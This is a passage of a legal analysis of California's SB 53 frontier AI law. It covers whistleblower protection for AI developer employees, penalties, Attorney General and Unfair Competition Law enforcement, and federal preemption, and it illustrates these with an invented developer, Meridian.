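- **A freelancer who works full-time for one developer under a long contract** may be able to persuade a court that she is really an employee. The Institute considers this argument possible, and Greenberg Traurig calls California's definitions of "employee" expansive.
- **A worker whom a staffing agency places at a developer** is an employee of the agency. Section 1102.5 defines "employer" to include a "client employer", which is broadly a business that gets workers from a labor contractor. So the developer may not retaliate against her for reporting a violation, if it meets that definition.
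- **An employee of an independent testing laboratory** has protection against the laboratory. Section 1102.5 does not require the violation to be her own employer's, so the laboratory may not fire her for reporting a developer's departure to the state. But nothing in either section clearly stops the developer from ending its contract with the laboratory.
- **A freelancer who tests models for several companies** probably has no protection under either section.

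Section 1107.1 arguably covers some employees of outside firms, because it defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities and does not add "of the frontier developer". A tester at an outside laboratory who assesses the risk of critical safety incidents would fit that wording. However, the Assembly committee recorded that the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the Legislature deleted a separate rule in the July draft that had covered outside firms. A court would probably give this history more weight than the missing words.

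The federal trade secret immunity covers more people. It applies to any "individual", and PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that the section treats contractors and consultants as employees. A freelance tester who reports a departure to the Attorney General in confidence therefore has immunity under trade secret law, but the developer can still end her contract.

Congress could close much of this gap by passing Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent.

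Protection can depend on location as well as employment status. The Institute notes that the Labor Code covers only employees whose contracts are under California law, so an evaluator in a developer's London office may lack the protection that a San Francisco colleague doing the same work has.

### Five people at Meridian

Suppose Meridian released its model without the promised outside test, and five people each have good reason to believe it did. They also learn of a separate danger of catastrophe that involves no violation of law. The table shows how California law would probably treat each report to the Attorney General.

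| Person | Covered employee? | May she report the departure? | May she report the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities | Yes, on almost any reading | Yes, under sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Yes, under section 1107.1 |
| Security engineer who protects the model weights | Probably | Yes, under section 1102.5 and probably section 1107.1 | Probably, under section 1107.1 |
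| Capabilities researcher with no safety duties | Probably not | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Probably not |
| Policy employee who drafts the framework and system cards | Uncertain, but probably not if she only writes documents | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Only if she is a covered employee |
| Contract tester who freelances for several developers | No | Probably not with protection from retaliation | No |

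Coverage under section 1107(b) depends on responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, not for complying with SB 53. The policy employee may therefore not be covered, even though she may know more about the framework than anyone else and could be the first to notice that a system card contradicts it. The Institute calls this result somewhat unusual. She has a much better claim to be a covered employee if she also runs Meridian's process for responding to incidents. If she only writes documents, she can still report the departure under section 1102.5, but she should be more careful than the evaluator about including trade secrets.

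## What protection a person who reports receives

Suppose Ruth is a covered employee because she tests models for dangerous capabilities at Meridian, the invented developer. Meridian has promised an outside test for biological weapons before every release. In April it releases a new model and claims in the system card that the test took place. Ruth knows that the laboratory Meridian normally uses had no opening until May, and she can find no test report in the release records. She concludes that Meridian departed from its framework.

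Ruth reports a violation on 20 April, and Meridian fires her on 10 June. Her report is mistaken, because Meridian had quietly hired a second laboratory, which finished the test in March, but only a few managers knew. California law may well protect her anyway, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

### Where an employee can report

Under section 1107.1, Ruth can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Meridian's internal investigator may not be a covered employee if he is a lawyer who has no responsibility for critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 would still protect Ruth if she reported a violation to him, but not if she reported a danger that broke no law.

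SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI and Luskin doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This ambiguity matters less because the federal Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

Covered employees can also call the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General refers each call to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. If the call concerns a danger but no violation, it may be hard to find an appropriate authority. The Institute notes that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

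These outside channels offer little confidentiality. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain Ruth's report through a public records request. The exemption does not mention reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, which would need some other exemption to be withheld. The Attorney General may also pass Ruth's report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the Attorney General must weigh certain risks, such as those to trade secrets, but need not weigh the risk of exposing Ruth. SB 53 expressly protects a covered employee's confidentiality only in the Attorney General's annual summary of reports.

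Neither section expressly protects an employee who goes to the press or the public, even, as the Institute points out, when the danger is imminent. Every recipient on the law's list is in government or inside the company, although Luskin describes SB 53 as protecting covered employees who "warn the public". If Ruth reports to the Attorney General and talks to a newspaper a week later, her report to the Attorney General keeps its protection, but Meridian could argue that it fired her over the newspaper story, which would make her case harder to win.

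### The anonymous internal process

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes this duty as applying to all frontier developers, but the statute limits it to large ones. If Ruth used the process, Meridian would have to send her monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, it would have to share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in her report.

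This process could have settled Ruth's case. If Meridian had told her in May about the second laboratory, she would have had no reason to go to the state. When the company has broken a promise, the quarterly reports to the board make it harder for a manager to hide the complaint, because the directors will see it. The Institute considers these reports the most important feature of the process.

SB 53 does not explain what makes an internal reporting process reasonable. The Institute worries that a company could assign the process to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom an employee might accuse. An accused executive would not receive the quarterly report on that complaint, but the text does not expressly bar the executive from otherwise running the process.

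The Institute thinks companies could probably identify many of the people who report anonymously, particularly if they let only covered employees use the process. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies to try. Ruth's report, for example, would mention the laboratory's May opening, which perhaps only four or five people at Meridian know about.

Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because Meridian can claim that it never knew who complained. Section 1102.5 covers retaliation based on mere suspicion that an employee made a report, while section 1107.1 refers only to retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information. If Meridian fired one of Ruth's colleagues because it wrongly suspected him, he would have a claim under section 1102.5. But he might have no claim under either section if the report concerned a danger that broke no law.

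SB 53 does not require companies to publish anything about their internal reporting processes, so outsiders have little way to learn how well companies run them. The Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin on 1 January 2027, will cover only the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. A company could mishandle dozens of internal complaints without any of them appearing in the summaries.

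### What the employee must prove

Ruth can sue Meridian for firing her, but only the Attorney General can sue it for departing from its framework. Section 1107.1 took effect only in January 2026, so older cases under section 1102.5 are the best guide to how her claim would go.

The state's model jury instructions, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), set out what an employee must prove under section 1102.5. For Ruth, the main elements are:

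- she disclosed information to one of the permitted recipients;
- she had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a violation of law;
- Meridian fired her or took some other adverse action;
- her disclosure was a contributing factor in that decision;
- Meridian's conduct was a substantial factor in causing her harm.

A person's motive for reporting doesn't affect whether she is protected, even if she dislikes her manager and hopes to embarrass him. She also doesn't have to cite SB 53 in her report.

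Ruth's belief was reasonable because she had two good pieces of evidence, and Meridian had withheld from almost everyone the fact that would have corrected her. If the second laboratory's certificate had been in the release records and she had not bothered to open it, Meridian would have a strong argument that her belief was honest but unreasonable.

If Ruth had made the same mistake but refused to work on the system card instead of reporting it, section 1102.5 would not have protected her. A judge would decide whether publishing the card broke the law, and it did not, because the outside test had taken place.

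### Telling managers what they already know

An employee who discovers a departure will often complain first to someone who already knows about it. If Meridian had really skipped the test, the manager Ruth complained to might have made that decision. Meridian could then argue that she had not "disclosed" anything to him.

The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), holding that section 1102.5 protects a report even when its recipient already has the information. According to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Whistleblower Statute Protects Employees* (2023), a bartender at an Orange County nightclub told the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. The owner, who presumably knew whether he had paid her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and fired her. Justice Liu wrote that to disclose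 can also mean "bringing into view in a particular context a type of information", as Gibson Dunn quotes him.

The court also made clear that the section protects every employee who reports a violation, not just the first. LCW's *Cal Supreme Court Says Whistleblower Statute Protects All Employees Who Report Wrongdoing* explains that if it protected only the first, employees would stay silent for fear that a colleague had already spoken. So five evaluators at Meridian could each complain about the same missing test, and the section would protect all of them. Section 1107.1 uses the same word, "disclosing", and a court would probably read it the same way.

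### What the employer must prove

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. Meridian will say that it fired Ruth because she missed deadlines or because it was shrinking her team, and it may have some evidence for this. The rules for cases where an employer had both retaliatory and legitimate reasons come from section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which the California Supreme Court interpreted in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022).

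According to Justice Kruger's (2022) opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Wallen Lawson managed the sale of PPG's paints in Lowe's stores in Southern California. Lawson claimed that his supervisor had instructed him to tint slow-selling paint to colors nobody had ordered, so Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually told the supervisor to end the practice, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, PPG fired Lawson on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's boss. Lawson had also been missing sales targets, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan that spring.

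A federal district court dismissed his retaliation claim before trial. It used a three-step test from discrimination law, under which an employee must finally prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Lawson's sales record made that difficult. The California Supreme Court held that the district court had used the wrong test, and that section 1102.6 sets out a different one in two stages:

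1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision.
2. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

A contributing factor can be small. The opinion quotes a federal case that defines it as any factor that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". An employee can therefore win even if the employer also had good reasons for firing her.

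SB 53 repeats this two-stage test almost word for word in section 1107.1, so it applies to reports of danger as well as reports of violations. If Ruth found a message in which her manager called her "the one who went to Sacramento" and suggested moving her out, that should be enough for the first stage. At the second stage, Ruth wins if the evidence about what Meridian would have done if she had not reported is evenly balanced. A list of planned job cuts from 1 April that included her name would help Meridian a great deal, since she had not yet reported anything. A bad performance review from late May would help it much less.

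Even with this test, a claim can take years. PPG fired Lawson in 2017, and a federal appeals court did not reverse the ruling against him until July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *PPG Must Face Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim in Win Reversal* (2024). Part of the delay came from a dispute over the correct test, which later employees won't have to repeat. But the case supports Luskin's prediction that litigation under SB 53 will be slow and expensive, especially because courts will also have to interpret the law's new definitions.

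### The 90-day presumption

Ruth may be able to shorten the first stage because Meridian fired her 51 days after her report. Since 1 January 2024, California has presumed retaliation in some cases when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the employee's protected activity. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason.

Ruth can claim this presumption for her report of a violation if she also sues under section 98.6, a general ban on retaliation. Section 98.6 protects conduct covered by Chapter 5, the Labor Code chapter that contains the whistleblower provision, section 1102.5. Summaries of the rule differ on whether it also applies to section 1102.5 directly. Rosenthal (2023), in *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims*, applies it to that section. Hinshaw's *The 12 Days of California Labor and Employment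 Series* mentions only section 98.6 and section 1197.5, which concerns equal pay. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) supports Hinshaw's description, since the bill did not put a presumption in section 1102.5.

The presumption less clearly applies to a report of danger alone, because SB 53 put section 1107.1 in a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not name. An employee could instead rely on section 98.6's broader ban on retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded" to employees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) notes that this phrase refers to rights under the Labor Code, which includes section 1107.1. The argument seems reasonable, but Meridian would probably contest it.

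In the committee's analysis, the bill's author also cited a state report in which just over 90% of retaliation claims filed with the Labor Commissioner, the official who enforces the Labor Code, ended in dismissal. She blamed this largely on the difficulty of proving an employer's motive. The figure covers all industries and predates the presumption, and some of the dismissed claims were presumably weak. Still, it suggests that employees with good legal rights often fail to prove their cases, which is why the first stage matters.

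### Good faith and reasonable cause

Under SB 53, a covered employee can use the anonymous internal process if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a violation or a sufficiently serious danger. The standard for protection from retaliation is higher, because she must also have reasonable cause for her belief.

Suppose Ruth had no evidence about the laboratory's schedule and had only heard a colleague joke that nobody had time for outside tests anymore. If she sincerely took this to mean that Meridian had skipped the test, SB 53 would let her use the anonymous process. But a joke is probably not reasonable cause, so if Meridian worked out who she was and fired her, she would probably have no claim under section 1107.1. The Institute identified this gap, and section 1102.5 does not fill it because it also requires reasonable cause.

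The lower standard makes some sense. A company can often check a rumor quickly, so it should want to hear about one, and an employee whose identity stays secret does not need protection from retaliation. But the gap between the two standards matters if the employee is identified, which the Institute thinks is likely.

An employee in this position could again rely on section 98.6. If SB 53 gives her a right to use the internal process, firing her for using it looks like retaliation for exercising a right under the Labor Code. Meridian would answer that the Legislature chose a stricter standard for retaliation claims and that a general statute should not undo that choice. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

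The gap between a good-faith belief and "reasonable cause" is easy to overstate. Luskin objects that SB 53 requires whistleblowers to have more than a good-faith belief, but the Institute considers "reasonable cause" favorable to whistleblowers, and it is the usual standard in California. Employees with a document, a test result or an email will generally meet it. Those who have only a suspicion may not, and they are the people most likely to want an anonymous process. If a developer's notice of rights explained only the good-faith standard, some of them could report without knowing that they might not be protected.

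### What a successful claim is worth

Ruth can ask a court for a temporary order before trial, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that Meridian retaliated. It could presumably order Meridian to take her back, or to keep paying her, while the case continues. In deciding whether an order is just, the court must consider whether her treatment would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. Meridian can appeal, but the appeal does not suspend the order. Meridian can still discipline or fire her for unrelated misconduct. The Institute says similar relief is available to any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, covered or not.

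The rest of what Ruth could win depends on whether she reported a violation or only a danger.

| Remedy | Report of a departure | Report of a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary court order | Yes | Yes |
| Attorney's fees, if she wins | If the court awards them | If the court awards them |
| Damages | Yes, through section 1102.5 | Not mentioned in section 1107.1 |
| Reinstatement and lost wages under section 98.6 | Yes | Not clearly |
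| Penalty of up to $10,000, paid to her | Yes | Arguable, under section 98.6 |

Section 1107.1 makes its remedies "cumulative" with those in all other California laws, so Ruth can combine it with section 1102.5, an older section that supports a private suit for damages. The state's model verdict form, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection* (2015), has lines for past and future lost earnings and for mental suffering. For an employee who reports a departure, this mostly answers Luskin's complaint about missing damages.

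The cumulative clause does not resolve the criticism for an employee who reports only a danger. It lets her add remedies she already qualifies for under other laws, but it does not create any. Section 1102.5 does not cover her report, and section 1107.1 lets her sue but specifies no recovery beyond court orders and attorney's fees. A court might infer that damages are available, since it would be odd to let her sue and recover her attorney's fees but not compensate her. But she would have to litigate the point, as Luskin predicts.

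She may have a better option outside the Labor Code. California allows employees to sue when an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy. One example, given in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), is firing someone for refusing to engage in price fixing. SB 53 arguably establishes a public policy against firing safety staff who warn the state of a catastrophe. Luskin thinks this kind of claim gives AI employees significant rights without the burdens of SB 53, though she finds it unclear whether the cumulative clause refers to it. The Legislature also provided, in a separate clause that helps here, that SB 53 does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The claim can also support punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. But it requires a discharge, so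 it would not help an employee whom Meridian demoted or moved to a pointless job.

The Institute's main complaint about the remedies is that they are too small. It calls the $10,000 penalty "meagre" and contrasts it with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 0.002% of that revenue. Before 2024, the penalty went to the state rather than to the whistleblower.

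Damages could be much larger than the maximum penalty. If Ruth earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work, her lost pay alone would be $600,000, or 60 times that penalty, and lost equity could add more. That money would matter to Ruth, but it would still be a small cost for a large developer that wants to protect a major release.

A lawsuit may also worry Meridian because Ruth's lawyers could demand internal records about the release and question the managers under oath, and much of what they learned could become public. Meridian could avoid most of that publicity if Ruth had agreed to take employment disputes to private arbitration. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits such agreements, while Senator Grassley's federal bill would void them for AI whistleblowers.

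## What the Attorney General can do about a violation

If Ruth had been right that Meridian skipped the test, the company could have owed at most $1 million under SB 53 for that departure. Section 22757.15 caps the civil penalty for a large frontier developer at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on "the severity of the violation." To impose the penalty, the Attorney General has to file a civil action and convince a court that the violation happened and was serious enough to justify the amount.

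The section does not explain how to measure severity. A court would probably consider how dangerous the violation was, how long it lasted, and whether the company knew about it or hid it. The court has less reason to consider the company's wealth, because SB 53 mentions only severity, while the Unfair Competition Law requires courts to consider the defendant's assets and net worth when setting a penalty.

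### How much $1 million matters

The bill's maximum penalty was $10 million until September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cut to $1 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest the penalty can reach, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. The original maximum of $10 million would have been 2% and 0.05%. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have let a court impose a penalty for the most serious violations of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been $20 million.

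Whether a $1 million penalty deters a departure depends on how much the company gains by departing. Suppose Meridian earns $500 million a year and expects its new model to add 10% to that, or about $1 million a week. Waiting six weeks for the outside laboratory would cost it about $6 million in revenue, so on these invented numbers the maximum penalty is cheaper than keeping the promise. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and take up managers' time, which may well worry a large developer more than the penalty.

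### Counting violations

The total also depends on the meaning of "violation", which SB 53 does not define. Suppose Meridian had promised to have each of three models tested before release, but released all three on 10 April, and the laboratory finished testing them on 20 May, 40 days later.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum total | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
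| The decision to skip testing | 1 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Each untested model | 3 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| Each day before the tests were finished | 40 | $40 million | 8% | 0.2% |
| Each model on each day | 120 | $120 million | 24% | 0.6% |

Counting by model seems most natural because Meridian promised a test before each release and broke that promise three times. A daily count is harder to defend because a promise to test before release is broken on the day of release, and leaving the model online does not obviously break it again. When California's Legislature wants a daily penalty, it can also provide one expressly, as it did for continuing violations in its hazardous waste law. A daily count would make more sense for a continuing promise, for example if a company committed to monitoring every internal use of a model and then switched the monitoring off for 40 days.

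One skipped test can also lead to several kinds of violation. Meridian departed from its framework, and its false system card was also a misstatement and probably a deficient transparency report, so the Attorney General could ask for up to $3 million over a single model. Meridian would argue that the state was penalizing it three times for the same conduct, and a court might reduce the amounts for that reason even if it agreed that there were three violations.

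In its report on the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune wrote that a violation could expose OpenAI to "millions of dollars in fines". Fines that large would be possible only if a court found more than one violation.

### What section 22757.15 leaves out

The section does not expressly let a court order a developer to comply. If Meridian announced that it would release another model without the promised test, the Attorney General could threaten a penalty but would need some other legal basis to stop the release.

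The Attorney General might be able to seek a remedy other than a penalty under the office's general powers. In *D'Amico v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1974), the California Supreme Court said the Attorney General can bring any civil action the office considers necessary to enforce state law, unless the Legislature has restricted that power. Meridian would reply that the Legislature restricted it by making a penalty the only remedy.

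SB 53 also gives nobody else a right to sue over a departure, so a customer, competitor or watchdog group cannot seek damages from Meridian for skipping a test. The Attorney General cannot fill gaps in the law by regulation either. An earlier version of the bill let the office adjust which developers the bill covered, but the Legislature removed that power and never gave the office authority to define a violation.

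### The Unfair Competition Law as a second route

The Unfair Competition Law fills some of these gaps. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and California courts treat almost any violation of another statute as one. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court described this as borrowing, in which a plaintiff bases a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on proof that the defendant broke another law. A developer that departs from its published framework violates SB 53, so the departure should qualify as an unlawful practice.

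The main benefit for the Attorney General would be the power to get an injunction. In a complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General described the office's power to stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage in unfair competition", and to collect a civil penalty for each act. Because this power covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, the state could go to court before Meridian released its next untested model.

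An injunction would still have a weakness peculiar to SB 53. If a court ordered Meridian to "comply with its framework", Meridian could delete its promise to run a test, publish a justification and release the model without disobeying the order. The court could instead order Meridian to run the test, but Meridian would object that the Legislature left it free to change its promises. An order against misstatements would last longer, because a developer can't remove its duty to tell the truth by amending its framework.

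The Attorney General could also use an SB 53 violation as the basis for an Unfair Competition Law claim against a smaller frontier developer, because the Unfair Competition Law has no revenue threshold. SB 53 itself prohibits misstatements by these developers but sets no penalty for making them.

Its maximum penalty is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is asking for that amount from each defendant in its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. But the number of violations can be very large. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation of the related false advertising law for each person who heard a misrepresentation. In 2022 a California appeals court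 upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

If Meridian sent a false claim about outside testing to 10,000 customers, counting them in a similar way would allow penalties of up to $25 million. People are much harder to count when the violation is only a departure from the framework that nobody outside the company heard about. The second route would therefore probably add penalties in misstatement cases and an injunction in departure cases.

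### Whether "only by the Attorney General" closes that route

A developer would point to section 22757.15(b), under which a civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". It would argue that the Legislature chose one enforcer and one remedy, and that a general statute like the Unfair Competition Law should not override that specific choice. The argument has some support in *Cel-Tech*, where the court held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law if the Legislature has considered a situation and decided that no lawsuit should be allowed.

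The argument is weakest against the Attorney General, whom the Legislature chose as enforcer. The office has already combined the two kinds of claim in another case, when it sued the streaming service Sling TV under both the enforcement section of the state's consumer privacy law and the Unfair Competition Law.

It is less clear whether other public officials can enforce SB 53. District attorneys can sue under the Unfair Competition Law in the name of the People, as the California Attorney General stated in a consumer case brought jointly with several of them. The city attorneys of the largest cities can also sue under that law. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek relief for violations across the state. San Francisco's city attorney used the same statute in 2024 to sue websites that make fake nude images with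 AI. If these officials can base such suits on violations of SB 53, many more officials could sue a developer than section 22757.15 suggests.

District attorneys can probably sue over a violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The word "only" in SB 53 limits who can seek "a civil penalty described in this section", and the Unfair Competition Law's penalty is described in a different statute. SB 53 also makes its duties cumulative and preserves remedies under existing law, which included the Unfair Competition Law when Newsom signed the bill. A developer could answer that this clause preserves only claims that people already had, and that nobody could sue over a departure before 2026. But the right to sue over unlawful practices has always grown as the Legislature makes more practices unlawful.

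Two more decisions favour borrowing:

- In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a private group sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The criminal statute it relied on named certain local officials who could bring a civil action. The California Supreme Court allowed the group's suit anyway.
- In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers sued over violations of a federal law on bank disclosures. Congress had repealed the section that let private people sue under that law. The court held that they could still borrow its requirements, because Congress had left state laws in place.

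Neither statute contained the word "only", so the comparison is imperfect. The most helpful precedent for a developer is *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013). It confirmed that a private plaintiff cannot base an unfair competition claim solely on a violation of the state's insurance practices statute, which private people have no right to enforce. The plaintiff won because the insurer had also advertised falsely, which broke other laws.

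In the California Consumer Privacy Act, the Legislature wrote that nothing in the act should serve as the basis for a private right of action "under any other law". It could have put the same sentence in SB 53 if it had wanted the same result, but it did not. The omission makes it more likely than not that a court would allow borrowing, even by private plaintiffs, though this is less certain for them than for public officials.

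### Private plaintiffs

Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after suffering an injury and losing money or property because of the unfair competition. Most people lose neither when a developer skips a test. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim has a better case, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss by buyers of locks falsely labelled as made in the United States in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). Even then, the customer could win an injunction or get money back, but not damages or civil penalties.

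Advocacy groups may qualify to sue more easily than individuals. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time helping members respond to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue if it spends resources responding to unfair competition that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. A watchdog group that diverted staff to warn customers about a developer's departure from its framework might meet that test, but one that investigated mainly to sue would not.

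Such groups have already begun suing AI developers under the statute. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. If courts find that these plaintiffs have standing, such groups might be able to sue over a departure even when the Attorney General refuses to act.

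### How the office learns of a departure

The Attorney General can start by looking for violations in what developers publish, as the Midas Project did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But this finds only departures that a company's own documents reveal, so it will miss a company that lies consistently.

Employees can fill some of that gap, and a section of the Labor Code older than SB 53 gives some protection to those who call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The section requires the office to keep the caller's identity, the employer's identity and the information itself confidential during its initial review, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It doesn't clearly cover the period afterward, when the office may need to question the company about facts that only a few people knew.

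The Office of Emergency Services also receives information that would interest the Attorney General, but SB 53 sets different rules for sharing the two main kinds. The agency may, but need not, pass reports of critical safety incidents to "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the Attorney General's office. That clause does not mention developers' summaries of risk from their internal use of models, and another clause restricts those summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know". A lawyer investigating a departure arguably has that need, but someone at the Office of Emergency Services would first have to notice that a summary conflicted with a framework and decide to tell the lawyer. The same problem arises if a developer doesn't send a quarterly summary, because only the agency expecting it would notice.

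### Investigative subpoenas

If the Attorney General suspects a violation, the office can demand documents and testimony. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department issue subpoenas during an investigation, before filing any lawsuit and without first proving a violation. The demand must be reasonably relevant to a matter the department may investigate. If the company refuses, the office can ask a court to order compliance.

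This power largely makes up for the missing right to request unredacted frameworks. The Attorney General could subpoena the blacked-out test limit in Meridian's framework, the model's score, and the emails in which managers discussed both. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should still exist.

Subpoenas take time, however, and a company can answer them narrowly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company mostly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

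### Staff

SB 53 provides no money for enforcement and creates no technical unit to help the Attorney General decide whether, for example, a model had "long-range autonomy". There appears to be no public count of how many people in the office work on AI. The complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Attorney General Rob Bonta, so the office can staff one large case, but the complaint doesn't show how many it could handle at once. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, by contrast, creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

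At a business conference on 30 September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and called this "a top priority for our office", according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* had told AI companies to expect enforcement from him. A future Attorney General could have different priorities, and SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate a report or explain a decision not to sue.

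### The time limit

SB 53 sets no limitation period. California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty payable to the People, and this seems to cover the penalty in section 22757.15. The limitation period for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law is four years.

The oldest accusation under the law concerns OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. If the one-year period applies and began that day, the Attorney General has until early February 2027 to seek a penalty under SB 53, but until February 2030 to sue over the same release as an unfair practice. The office could argue that the one-year period began only when it could have discovered the violation, or that each day without the safeguards was a new violation. It could also ask OpenAI to sign an agreement suspending the deadline, which companies under investigation often do to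 avoid an immediate lawsuit.

A one-year limit is adequate for a departure that outsiders notice within a week, but it works poorly for a breach of a redacted promise or a skipped internal test, because an employee may not feel safe reporting either until she has left the company. This is perhaps the strongest practical reason for the Attorney General to plead the Unfair Competition Law whenever possible.

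### The annual report on employee disclosures

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized, aggregated annual report on disclosures from covered employees.

The report should give lawmakers their first official indication of whether employees are using the law, but it will be hard to interpret. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to state how many disclosures led to an investigation. The law covers so few companies that even a short description of a complaint could reveal its source, so the office may publish little more than a number. A count of zero could mean that developers kept their promises, or that employees were afraid to report or didn't know about the hotline.

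### Federal law and federal contracts

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The preemption clause adds little, since federal law already prevails over conflicting state law. But combined with the severability clause, it should encourage a court to strike only the conflicting part of SB 53.

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services decides that the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates SB 53. This option covers only incident reporting, so a developer could not use it to avoid complying with its framework.

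Congress could preempt state AI laws, including SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration to prepare a proposal for Congress to preempt them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution, for instance because it burdens interstate commerce. The interstate commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the US Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on the sale of pork from other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

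No federal statute appears to have displaced SB 53 so far. On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with how to govern advanced AI, and suggested that California's experience could inform federal policy. The larger danger to enforcement may be a federal law that developers support. Congress could copy SB 53's duties, give them to a federal agency and prevent states from enforcing their own versions. Developers would still have to comply with their frameworks, but California's Attorney General could no longer enforce that duty.

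### A First Amendment challenge

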